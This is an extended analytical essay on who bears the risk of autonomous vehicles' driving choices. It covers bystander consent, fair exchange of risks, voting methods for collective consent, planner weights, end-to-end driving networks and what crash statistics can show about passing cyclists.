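A pedestrian near a robotaxi bears part of the risk of somebody else's trip, though she has signed no agreement to do so. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends looking for ethically problematic combinations of three roles: being exposed to a risk, benefiting from it and deciding on it. The pedestrian may be exposed to the risk without benefiting from it or deciding on it.

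### Asking everyone

The most direct way to respect a person outside the vehicle would be to ask her permission, but in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson explains why this can't work as a general rule. If imposing a risk required the actual consent of everyone it endangered, any resident could forbid all the others to drive in their town, and any neighbour could forbid you to heat your house with coal. The result would be what he calls "a society of stalemates", with people constantly blocking each other. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* also concludes that each member of society would have a veto.

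Getting everyone outside the vehicle to consent is as hard with AVs as with human-driven cars. In a town of 50,000 people where 99.99% agreed to AVs, five people would still refuse. The vehicles couldn't simply avoid those five, because they would have to identify every pedestrian first. If the five could veto only AVs, they would still face human drivers, who may be more dangerous and whose risk they never accepted either.

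Individual consent works when only a few people are exposed. For the experiment in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), volunteers signed consent forms before walking in front of a self-driving vehicle. They learned from a printed sheet that they would make 20 crossings, that the vehicle used AI to detect them, that a human safety passenger would be on board, and that the vehicle would first start 4.3 metres away. Someone crossing an ordinary street gets no such sheet and may not notice that an approaching car has no driver.

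### Consent by using the road

Pedestrians may consent to the risk without saying so, which philosophers call tacit consent. Everyone knows that roads are dangerous, so anyone who steps onto one might be said to accept the danger.

The argument that people consent to the risk by using the road has some force for those with a real choice. A cyclist who rides for pleasure on a busy road, with a quiet path beside it, has accepted some of the risk. But a child who walks to school along the only road has not, and neither has a man who can't drive and needs to reach the shops. They lack both of the last section's conditions for valid consent, understanding and the ability to refuse. Goodall concludes that the risk an AV places on a road user should depend partly on how vulnerable that person is and whether the exposure is voluntary. A blanket assumption of consent would ignore both factors.

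Tacit consent also justifies too much. If walking beside a road means accepting whatever happens there, the pedestrian has accepted drunk drivers as well. Her presence shows at most that she accepts traffic that follows reasonable rules, and it doesn't show which passing distance is reasonable.

### What each person could reasonably accept

Under hypothetical consent, a rule is justified if the people it affects would agree to it, or couldn't reasonably refuse it, after considering everyone's position fairly. This test can be applied without contacting the pedestrian.

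Hansson objects that people in this imagined agreement might use different methods for choosing under risk, and nobody has shown that they would still reach the same answer. If they all used the same method, that method alone would determine the answer and the agreement would add nothing. The two versions of the veil of ignorance likewise led to different passes on the narrow road.

The idea is still useful for comparing individual complaints. In one of Hansson's examples, a factory has a gas leak. Sending in the only available repairman gives him a 90% chance of dying, while releasing the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one individual. Ten expected deaths is a lot to accept for the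 sake of fairness, and plenty of people would disagree with him. But the repairman clearly has a stronger complaint than any single neighbour.

On the narrow road, individual complaints depend on how often each person is there. Suppose that AVs overtake a bicycle courier 20 times every working day, or 5,000 times a year, while a leisure cyclist experiences 20 such passes a year and an AV owner's car makes 20. At the invented risks per pass, their yearly chances of serious injury are

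| | Courier | Leisure cyclist | AV owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 3% | 0.012% | 0.002% |
| Wide pass | 1.5% | 0.006% | 0.01% |

The wide pass lowers the courier's annual risk by 1.5 percentage points and raises the owner's by 0.008. The courier could reasonably refuse the close pass, and the owner would struggle to explain why his small extra risk should matter more, even though the wide pass injures slightly more people in total. If there were no couriers on the road, the owner would have a slightly stronger complaint than the leisure cyclist, because he has 0.008 points at stake and the cyclist has 0.006. A regulator who wanted to apply hypothetical consent would therefore need to know how concentrated the risk is, as well as the average per pass.

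### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution doesn't rely on consent. He develops it by proposing a rule, finding what is wrong with it and changing it.

1. Nobody should be exposed to a risk unless a greater benefit outweighs it. This would let a company endanger a cyclist whenever its passengers gained enough.
2. The benefit must go to the person exposed. This would stop all traffic, because a stranger's car trip does nothing for the cyclist.
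3. Several people may expose each other to the same risk if each of them benefits overall. You may drive near me because I may drive near you.
4. The exchange may involve different risks, as long as the whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while other people live near the factory that makes the things she buys.
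5. The system must also be equitable. Otherwise, one class could do all the dangerous work and receive barely enough to make it worthwhile.

The third rule fits ordinary driving only for people who drive, because children and blind people bear the risk without being able to impose it in return. AVs could reduce this imbalance by carrying them, but not if the vehicles are too expensive or, like those on trial in London, have no room for a wheelchair.

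The difference between the last two rules matters most for AVs. The next example is also invented, and shows a region's yearly serious injuries.

| | Cyclists | Car occupants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers today | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| AVs that pass close | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| AVs that pass wide | 34 | 38 | 72 |

Both kinds of AV make both groups safer, so both would satisfy the fourth rule if today's traffic is the right comparison. They would also satisfy the European experts' rule that no category of road user may end up worse off. But AVs that pass closely cut injuries by 50% for occupants and only 20% for cyclists, while AVs that pass widely cut them by 37% and 32%. A cyclist could accept that close-passing AVs are safer for her than today's traffic and still complain, under the fifth rule, that she didn't get a fair share of the improvement.

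Hansson calls the fifth rule preliminary, and it doesn't define a fair share. A fair share could mean equal percentage reductions in injuries, equal numbers of injuries avoided, or a larger benefit for the group that was worse off to begin with. Today's traffic is also a lenient standard for AVs, since cyclists never agreed to the danger from human drivers. The rule's main advantage is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which must justify the risk to each cyclist and can't just point to fewer injuries overall.

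### Who created the danger

On the fair exchange view, the cyclist and the passenger share the benefits and burdens of a transport system. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, thinks it also matters which of them created the danger. He argues that designers should by default place the higher chance of harm on the AV's user rather than on an innocent outsider.

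He starts from an example by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through freak bad luck and heads towards a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but he chose an activity known to endanger others, and the pedestrian did not. If one of them must be hurt, it seems unfair for the pedestrian to suffer for the driver's choice. But because the driver was careful, his responsibility is slight, so the pedestrian should accept some of the harm if it can be divided. For example, she should accept a broken finger if that would leave the driver with a broken leg instead of killing him.

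Kauppinen is writing about accidents. If the same reasoning applies to everyday driving, it favours the wide pass on the narrow road, which puts the higher risk on the occupants.

This argument suits an owner who drives for fun better than some other people in AVs. Kauppinen accepts that someone rushing a heart attack victim to hospital has a full excuse, because the harm of staying at home would be too great. A woman who takes a robotaxi home at one in the morning has a partial excuse, and a child in the back seat didn't choose to make the trip. The company that profits from the trip isn't in the car. A rule that moved all the risk from pedestrians to passengers could therefore still put that risk on people who had little choice.

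People outside the vehicle can also lose some of their protection. In another of Kauppinen's examples, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, and could save them only by swerving onto the pavement and risking the life of a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not swerve, even though three lives are at stake against one, because the students' recklessness created the danger.

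He concedes that people are better than AI systems at recognising this kind of responsibility quickly, and sees this as a reason to restrict AVs where they often interact with people. The reason is weaker in everyday driving, because an AV can leave a cyclist more room without judging her character. It can treat everyone riding normally at the side of the road as innocent.

### Road tests and research ethics

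Consent is especially hard to assume when a company is still finding out how its vehicle behaves. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies testing AVs on public roads are running an experiment on everyone the vehicles encounter. Simulation can't replace these tests because too many strange things happen on real streets. For example, one Google car came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom.

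American rules on research with human subjects mostly don't bind companies testing autonomous vehicles, since the government doesn't fund their tests. Goedicke and colleagues apply the ethical principles behind the rules anyway. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, which test riders can give but passers-by can't. Beneficence requires researchers to minimise harm, so companies should tell each other about dangerous situations instead of each having to discover them. Justice requires a fair distribution of burdens and benefits, but testing puts the public at risk to produce knowledge for the company.

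Medicine offers a precedent for research without individual consent. Ambulance crews sometimes test new treatments on unconscious patients. American rules allow this without assuming that the patients consent, but an ethics board must approve each study, and researchers must consult community representatives beforehand and publish information about the study and its results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by public authorities serves much of the same purpose for AV tests, provided that the authorities have good data.

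The comparison with emergency medical trials supports consulting the public more than it supports the tests themselves. An unconscious patient needs treatment and may benefit from the new one, while a pedestrian needs nothing from the test vehicle. A permit from a distant transport agency is a poor substitute for asking the people who live on the route. Goedicke and colleagues want companies to share operating data, with more detail on crashes, near-crashes and times when the automated system disengaged. They acknowledge this is an imperfect proxy for consent. Sharing data could benefit the public by preventing later injuries, but it wouldn't compensate people already hurt.

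In Recommendation 3, the European experts say policymakers and companies should define which simulations and closed-track tests a vehicle must pass before it enters an open road, and who certifies that it is ready. They should also reduce the danger to "uninformed road users", for example by having a safety driver in the vehicle and confining it to a set area, and companies should provide evidence that these measures work. Bonnefon and colleagues also tell companies and officials not to encourage unrealistic expectations of the technology. These recommendations protect uninformed pedestrians without informing them or giving them a say in whether the test takes place.

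Testing in effect continues after a commercial service begins, because a company that updates its software keeps learning from how the vehicles behave around people who don't know about the update. The reasons for telling a neighbourhood about a first trial therefore also apply to a later update that changes how close the vehicles pass to people.

### When one camera records several people

The European experts found the same problem with data. An AV's cameras record its passengers, pedestrians and other drivers together, and these people may want different things done with the recording. Suppose an AV nearly hits a cyclist. She wants the recording as evidence, the passenger wants the company to delete it because it shows where he was that night, and an insurer wants a copy. If each of them could decide what happens to the recording, their decisions would conflict.

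Bonnefon and colleagues recognise that pedestrians cannot realistically opt out of data collection in a public place. Even someone who could opt out might still lose privacy, because algorithms can infer private facts about them from data on similar people. Recommendation 9 therefore calls for legal guidelines that protect people as members of groups, and for ways to resolve conflicts over data, based on research and "extensive public deliberation".

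Under Recommendation 10, road users should at least be informed of the data collection as they enter the area, through street signs, flashing icons, sounds or messages on a device. This notice gives them a choice only if they can take another route. The same would be true of a sign warning pedestrians that AVs are being tested.

Consent is even harder for physical risk than for data. A company can blur a face or delete a recording later, but it can't undo a collision. And a pedestrian who somehow opted out of the sensors would be in greater danger, because the vehicle has to detect her to avoid her. The experts saw that individual consent fails for bystanders' data and suggested that the public should help work out what replaces it. That reasoning still carries over fairly easily to bystanders' safety, since the people being recorded are largely the same people who could be hit.

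### Giving permission as a group

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies" for data that individuals can't control, including data from surveillance in public spaces. A randomly selected group, representative of the wider population, would hear from the different sides and discuss whether to consent on everyone's behalf, and on what conditions. An assembly for AVs might agree to a service if the vehicles left at least 1.5 metres when passing cyclists.

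Kyi and colleagues imagined how such assemblies could work and what they would require, but did not run one. To show that people can settle privacy preferences together, they cite a study in which participants agreed in 97.5% of scenarios, in just over three minutes on average. Agreeing on passing distances would probably take longer, because a distance that benefits one person could lead to another's injury.

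If the assembly still disagrees at the end, it needs a way to turn its members' views into a decision. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* offers several methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Each voter ranks the options and marks which are acceptable. The methods then produce a list of the options that have collective consent, which may include all, some or none of them. Someone else chooses from that list.

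There are three reasons to exclude an option: too few people may approve of it, it may impose too much on a minority, or there may be a clearly better alternative. A hypothetical vote illustrates each reason.

### Five passing rules and 100 voters

A town has to decide how AVs may overtake cyclists on narrow roads. Of the 100 voters, 70 mostly travel by car and 30 are vulnerable road users. The car users rank five possible rules in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the vulnerable road users rank them in reverse. All 70 car users accept A, B and C, 25 of them also accept D, and 10 of those 25 also accept E. The 30 vulnerable road users accept C, D and E.

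| Rule | Approvals | 50% threshold | Veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pass close at full speed | 70 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| B. Pass close but slow down | 70 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| C. Leave a medium gap and slow down | 100 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| D. Pass wide | 55 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| E. Never pass on narrow stretches | 40 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

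An approval threshold allows every rule that enough voters accept. At a 50% threshold, rule A passes with 70 approvals whether the other 30 people mildly dislike it or are terrified of it.

The "disapproval veto core" protects minorities. A group can block a rule if every member rejects it and

share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − (size of group / number of voters)

The 30 vulnerable road users all prefer the other four rules, which are 80% of the options, to A. Since 0.8 is more than 1 − 0.30 = 0.7, they can block A. A group with the same preferences would need at least 21 people to do this, because with 20 people, 0.8 is not more than 1 − 0.20 = 0.8.

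One way to understand the formula is to imagine that each voter has an equal budget for striking out options. Striking out one of the five rules uses a fifth of the town's total budget. Twenty of the 100 voters have exactly that much, and the definition requires slightly more. The 30 can strike out A but not B as well, since they prefer only 60% of the options to B. The formula also protects car users. Rule D has majority approval, but the 45 car users who reject it can strike it out, because they all prefer A, B and C, and 0.6 is more than 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

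The veto core has a serious weakness. It can allow a rule that almost everyone rejects if the objectors disagree about what they would prefer. The approval-weighted version corrects this by dividing the size of the group by the number of people who approve the rule, instead of by all voters. A group can then block a rule that all its members reject if

size of group / number of approvers > 1 − share of options that every member prefers

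The 30 voters can now block rule B too, because 30/70 is about 0.43, which is more than 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Any rule that more than half the voters reject also fails automatically. Small groups gain little, since 10 voters can block 11% of the options instead of 10% if everyone else approves, while 45 can block 82% instead of 45%.

The third test removes rules that are clearly worse than another. It compares them in pairs, counting a voter only if she accepts one and rejects the other, or rejects both but dislikes one more. Seventy people prefer rule A to rule C, but they accept both, so they aren't counted and C wins by 30 votes to 0. C beats the other rules in the same way and is the only one left. This is a reasonable way to find a rule that everyone can accept, but it gives no weight to how much the 70 prefer A.

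### Results on moral survey data

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* also reports computer experiments with these methods on several datasets, including the Moral Machine answers and a survey about who should receive a donated kidney. Each of these two datasets supplied 60 simulated elections with 100 options. The table shows how many of each dataset's 60 elections went wrong.

| Method | Moral Machine: allowed an option without majority approval | Moral Machine: failed to protect a minority | Kidneys: allowed an option without majority approval | Kidneys: failed to protect a minority |
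|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Veto core | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approval-weighted version avoids both failures by design, so its zero failure counts mainly confirm the mathematics and provide little evidence about people. The kidney results show that a simple majority can often override a minority in practice. That never happened in the AV data, so these elections give no evidence that cyclists need a veto.

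The Moral Machine elections couldn't really have provided consent from people outside the vehicle. The voters were 137 countries, each represented by average preferences estimated from its users' choices. An average for Germany or Japan hides any disagreement between cyclists and drivers there. The options were 100 random combinations of 24 moral features, such as the ages of the people in danger. The researchers generated the countries' approvals themselves, for example by assuming that each country accepted its favourite 20%, 30% or 40% of the options.

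All 60 elections contained at least one option that every country "approved", but this result follows from averaged preferences and an assumed level of tolerance. A trial in which a few hundred road users stated which passing distances they accept would be far more informative.

### Who votes, on what, and why the losers are bound

Someone has to decide who counts as a voter before the formulas can be applied. If the town also lets 50 car commuters from outside vote, and they all accept A, the same 30 vulnerable road users become 20% of 150 voters and can no longer block A under the basic veto core, even though they face the same danger on the road. Children who walk to school probably won't be on the list of voters. A town could give more votes to the people most at risk, but it would have to decide how many before using the formulas.

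Whoever controls the list of options can also cheat easily. Suppose a manufacturer adds a sixth rule that is identical to A except that it leaves one more centimetre. The 30 rank it just above A. They prefer only four of the six options (67%) to the new rule, short of the 70% they need to block it, so it passes the basic veto core. The approval-weighted version would catch this copy, but if the manufacturer added a second one, the best of the three close-pass rules would get through. Whoever controls the list should therefore be independent of the companies and should merge proposals that differ only trivially.

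Voters can also cheat by lying about which rules they reject, though *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* assumes that they answer truthfully. If the 70 car users all pretended to reject C, D and E, the basic veto core would leave only B, which they prefer to C. Under the approval-weighted version, the same lie would leave no rule at all. An AV on a narrow road has to do something, so a town would need to agree in advance on what happens if no rule is left. Otherwise it would be back to Hansson's stalemate. Discussion before the vote might discourage such lies, since people would have to explain to a cyclist in person why a medium gap was unacceptable.

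The hardest question is why people who are outvoted should be bound by the result. If 15 cyclists reject a rule and the rest of the town approves it, those 15 haven't consented in any ordinary sense. According to a footnote in the paper, readers can think of "approval" instead of "consent". The town may still have the authority to decide, for the democratic reasons given earlier, but that authority doesn't come from the cyclists' permission.

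It also can't depend entirely on vote counts. If two of the 100 voters use wheelchairs, they could not block any of the five rules by themselves, however dangerous it was for them. Their protection has to come from limits that apply before anyone votes, such as the European experts' baseline rule, and from Hansson's requirement of a fair share. A town that adopted rule C could also owe them something more specific, such as a dropped kerb and a safe crossing on roads that AVs use.

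## What stops a public decision or a user's choice from governing how the vehicle drives?

Suppose a citizens' panel concludes that AVs should "give cyclists more protection". Software can't follow that sentence, so people have to turn it into

1. a measurable target, such as halving the cyclist's risk each time an AV overtakes
2. a weight or limit in the software that plans the vehicle's path
3. test scenarios that show how the vehicle behaves
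4. a condition for approval
5. a check on the road afterwards.

A public decision can change meaning at every step of its translation into engineering requirements. "More protection" for cyclists might refer to injuries per pass or injuries per year. If AVs halved the injuries per pass but overtook three times as often as human drivers, the company would meet the per-pass target while cyclists suffered 50% more injuries per year. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) lists "value-laden terms" that still need a technical specification. An owner's choice needs the same translation, because a setting called "protect cyclists" does nothing until an engineer decides what it changes.

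### A planner with explicit weights

In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planner that makes this translation openly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes four steps:

1. The software generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts them by validity. It may use a trajectory that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk" only if it has no better option.
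3. It gives each of the best available trajectories a cost for risk, comfort and progress. If none is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest trajectory for a moment, then starts again.

Risk is again probability times harm, as in the Google patent. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If a car runs into a cyclist travelling in the same direction,

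change in cyclist's speed = difference in speed × car's mass / combined mass

If a 1,900 kg car hits a cyclist while going 5 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg, the collision changes the cyclist's speed by 4.75 metres per second and the car's by 0.25. The software converts these speed changes into estimates of harm, using one formula for people inside vehicles and another for people without protection, both fitted to American crash records. The researchers left out age and sex, and declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so the software has no weight for that difference, even if a panel cared about it.

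The cost for risk combines four principles:

- **Total risk:** the average of everyone's risk
- **Equality:** the differences between people's risks
- **Priority for the worst-off:** the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who create danger, for example by breaking traffic rules or driving a heavy vehicle

In the invented narrow-road example, the cyclist's risk is 6 in a million with a close pass and 3 with a wide one, while the occupant's is 1 with a close pass and 5 with a wide one. The close pass has a slightly lower average risk, 3.5 against 4, but the wide pass is more equal because the two people's risks differ by 2 instead of 5. A planner that considered only average risk and equality would choose the wide pass unless it gave average risk more than six times the weight of equality.

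A panel might pick equal weights because they sound neutral, but they can make the planner choose a path that is worse for both people. Suppose the AV could also take a path that gave each person a risk of 5.9. On total risk and equality alone, that path would score 5.9 + 0 = 5.9 and the wide pass would score 4 + 2 = 6, so the planner would choose the new path for its lower score. Tolksdorf and colleagues report a related criticism, that some of the planner's principles can directly conflict.

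Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the AV's risk and a standard version that ignored risk. The 100 highest risks to vulnerable road users were much lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the 100 highest risks to the AV were similar. In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to vulnerable road users was about the same under both. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. That explanation is reasonable, but the planner still shifted estimated risk without clearly changing injuries.

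The researchers proposed no weights for real use. They wanted all road users to agree on them, starting with studies of what users prefer.

### When the estimate is wrong

A panel could express its decision as a weight of 1.5 on the cyclist's risk. The software would then compare

close pass: 1.5 × 6 + 1 = 10

wide pass: 1.5 × 3 + 5 = 9.5

and choose the wide pass, as the panel wanted. But the software doesn't know that the true risk of the close pass is 6. If it estimates 5, the comparison becomes

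close pass: 1.5 × 5 + 1 = 8.5

wide pass: 1.5 × 3 + 5 = 9.5

and the AV passes close. The weight is still 1.5, so an auditor who inspected only the weight would report that the company had carried out the panel's decision.

Even an estimate of 5.6, about 7% too low, would cancel the decision's effect. So would underestimating the cyclist's risk by a little over 11% on both passes. Errors of this size are plausible. American regulators estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. If police records miss more injuries to cyclists than to car occupants, a model fitted to them will underestimate the risk of cycling.

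The estimate can also leave out what the cyclist knows. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that the Munich planner calculates risk only from the AV's perspective. An AV in someone's blind spot can predict that person's movements well even though the person can't predict the AV's.

A personal setting has the same weakness. An owner who sets the ethical knob to 0.4 gives the cyclist 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as much weight as the occupant, but the same estimation error would still make the car pass close to the cyclist.

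A larger weight leaves more room for error. With a weight of 2, the AV would still pass wide as long as it estimated the risk of the close pass above 5. But the panel would have to choose this margin knowingly, because a larger weight also makes the AV accept more danger to its occupants when the estimates are right. Setting a maximum acceptable risk doesn't avoid the problem, because a limit of 5.5 blocks the close pass at its true risk of 6 but allows it if the AV estimates the risk at 5.

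A minimum distance is harder to cancel by accident. If the rule is to leave 1.5 metres or wait, the software has to measure the gap correctly but doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the gap is. But 1.5 metres may be too little beside a fast truck and more than necessary at walking pace.

### Planners that learn

Since 2023, researchers have tried to build similar judgements into planners that learn. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use reinforcement learning, the kind of training with rewards and penalties that Waymo also uses. Their planner earns rewards for ordinary driving goals, and a separate cost measures the risk to all road users. Training looks for the behaviour with the highest reward for which

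expected total risk cost ≤ threshold

If the vehicle's behaviour exceeds the risk threshold, training increases the weight given to risk until it no longer does. A panel could therefore set the threshold and let training find the weight, which may suit people who can say how much risk is too much but not how many minutes of delay a cyclist's safety is worth.

But the threshold applies to an average, so the vehicle could make up for close passes on one road by driving cautiously on another. The researchers also gave the planner unusually good predictions of where pedestrians and cyclists would go, by adding some noise to recordings of their actual movements, which a vehicle on the road would not have in advance.

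Other researchers ask people which behaviour they prefer instead of using numbers. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a module to take over when braking could not prevent a crash and choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios and labelled each with the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two people with no training in ethics compared pairs of trajectories and picked the one they considered more ethical. A second model learned to predict their answers, and its predictions supplied 70% of the module's reward in training.

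The module trained on this feedback chose the labelled action in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3% without the feedback. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the module had learned ethics as people practise it.

Their evidence for this is weak. The module never swerved left, although that was the labelled action in half of the scenarios, so a module that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. Such a one-sided failure may have more to do with training than with anyone's moral views. The researchers say that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the preferences, and acknowledge that two raters can't represent the public.

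The experiment is more useful as a warning about procedure. If a town adopted a written rule and the manufacturer then refined its software with paid raters, the raters' preferences could unintentionally replace the town's decision. This could also happen in ordinary driving. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) includes a driving system trained on people's choices between video clips and tests it on emergency braking and left turns.

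### Systems with no weight to set

In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns sensor data into driving actions. Tesla announced a switch to this approach in 2023, following the British company Wayve, according to Fortune (2025). In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a February talk, Ashok Elluswamy said that Tesla's network takes in roughly two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, and produces two actions, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. Engineers also call the numbers inside such a network weights, but none of them individually represents the value of a cyclist's safety, so there is no weight they could set to the panel's 1.5.

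Elluswamy thinks separate rules work badly because the right action depends on the whole scene. He showed a Tesla waiting for a flock of chickens to cross, including one straggler, and joked about having to build a "chicken leg detector". His objection is fair when applied to writing a rule for every situation, but a public decision about cyclists might need only one or two limits, which a company can impose in several ways.

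One option is to check the network's output. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving model also produces a compact description of the objects and roads around the vehicle, which lets other software check the planned path. In August 2026, Waymo called its separate validation layer "non-negotiable" and warned that a pure end-to-end system risks failures nobody can explain. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the company's driving model with independent safety checks. Software that already has a cyclist's position could presumably block any pass closer than 1.5 metres.

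Such a check sets a minimum distance, but the network still determines whether the vehicle leaves 1.5 metres or 2. Waymo's validation layer relies partly on AI, so it can also make mistakes.

Training targets can influence how the vehicle drives above the floor. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores possible trajectories and treats those above −0.6 as good examples to learn from. The researchers set that cut-off by experiment. No citizen could judge whether −0.6 is fair, but engineers could carry out a panel's decision by giving close passes a lower score. They would then have to measure how the vehicle drives, because changing the score doesn't guarantee a particular change on the road.

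The source of the training data also matters. *DriveZero* (2026) says that most end-to-end systems imitate recordings of human driving, although its own planner uses reinforcement learning instead. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) discusses methods that learn from human takeovers. People usually take over when they themselves feel unsafe or embarrassed. A cyclist who feels unsafe can't take over, so her discomfort enters the data only if the person in the car notices it.

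A company can also test the finished network. Tesla takes an old recording in which the car drove too close to a pedestrian, recreates the scene in a simulator and checks whether a newer network leaves more room. Tesla could do the same with a thousand narrow roads. But the simulator is itself a neural network, and it left out a stop sign in the scene Elluswamy showed. He considered the sign unimportant for that test, but a missing ditch would ruin a test of the narrow road.

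Elluswamy responds to the complaint that nobody can understand such a network by saying that engineers can attach probes to it and examine its reasoning. This helps them find out whether the car detected the cyclist, but it would not necessarily show how much danger to the passenger the system would allow in order to protect the cyclist. Neither his talk nor Waymo's two accounts of its design gives a figure for that tradeoff.

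An end-to-end network can follow a user's setting only if the company trains it to. The company would have to give the network the setting as an input and train it on many examples of how each position should change the driving.

### Tests before approval

Standard safety tests may miss the rules an AV follows when making tradeoffs between road users. Suryana and colleagues examined the UN's reference models of a competent and careful driver, which cover situations such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking. Everyone benefits if the AV reacts well in those situations. An AV could do very well on such tests and still treat cyclists badly on a narrow road, where giving one person more room means giving another less.

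A useful test would therefore include a conflict of interest. The examiner could vary the width of the road, the cyclist's speed and the distance to the ditch, then record how much room the AV leaves, how fast it passes and how long it waits. Examiners already test some skills separately. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) includes results for how an AV responds to a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane. Examiners could test how it passes a cyclist in the same way. They should keep some scenarios secret, or companies could train their vehicles mainly to pass the test.

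The result has to include speed, because a company that had to meet only a distance target could leave 1.6 metres and pass at 50 miles per hour.

### Counting injuries on the road

Developers can reply that results matter more than weights, and the results are impressive. Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes that injured someone with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

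| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

All three groups have become much safer, as the European experts' baseline rule requires. The figures don't support the worry that AVs protect their customers by endangering cyclists. They are weaker evidence of whether each group got a fair share of the improvement. With counts of 7 and 9, for example, the difference between pedestrians and cyclists could easily be chance.

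Waymo's airbag figures show how hard it is to infer a tradeoff rule from crash data. Crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags deployed were 95% less frequent than the human benchmark. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those in which only other vehicles' airbags deployed, which were a little more than 50% less frequent. This difference doesn't show that Waymo shifts danger onto other drivers, because 34 of its 79 airbag crashes were front-to-rear, and many of those may have been human drivers running into the back of a Waymo.

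Dilemmas are even rarer. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury in all those miles, and perhaps none of them involved a choice between people. A regulator would have to wait many years to see how the vehicles behave in real dilemmas, so simulation is the only practical check.

Smaller changes in everyday risk also take a long time to detect. Waymo has about one cyclist injury crash per 30 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, a regulator would need about 740 million miles of driving before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 13 billion miles both before and after, each 48 times the total distance Waymo had driven.

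Pedestrian deaths are too rare to be much help in judging how safely a fleet drives. Li and Okhrin cite 7,522 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2022, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the distance Americans drive at about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is about one pedestrian death per 425 million miles. Even a fleet that killed no pedestrians would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no worse than this average.

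Personal settings would increase the mileage needed to detect a rise. If owners split evenly among five settings, each setting would collect only a fifth of the miles, and the whole fleet would have to drive 65 billion miles to detect a 20% rise under one of them.

The British government rejected a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will produce too little data. That reasoning holds for injuries but not for passing distances, which can be measured on every pass. If 2% of 10,000 passes were closer than the rule allows, there would be 200 violations, give or take about 27 by chance, so a rise to 300, or 3%, would be obvious. A fleet making ten million passes a year would make 10,000 in about nine hours. A public decision is therefore more likely to govern how the vehicle drives if it specifies behaviour that anyone can measure on each pass.

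### Secrecy and updates

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their designs to themselves. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines the barriers to sharing even safety-critical data. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that Waymo described its architecture in December 2025 to try to build trust after its cars had been involved in deadly incidents with pets.

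Waymo can fairly say that it is open about results. American companies must report AV crashes to the federal road safety agency, and Waymo publishes the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat its analysis. But those reports may omit incidents in which a car frightens a cyclist without causing a crash or injury.

Secrecy hinders inspecting a vehicle's software more than it hinders measuring the vehicle's behaviour. A company can publish how much room its vehicles leave without revealing how the software works. Regulators could require that figure for every city and examine the software's design in confidence only when the figure looks bad.

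Updates are harder to deal with because a vehicle may drive differently a year after a regulator approves it. Waymo's software flags poor driving, the company creates better examples for retraining, and it tests the new version in simulation. It releases the update only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. This is a sensible safeguard against dangerous updates, but it may not stop an update that changes who bears the risk. On the invented road, a reviewer who looked only at total injuries would count a switch from wide to close passing as an improvement.

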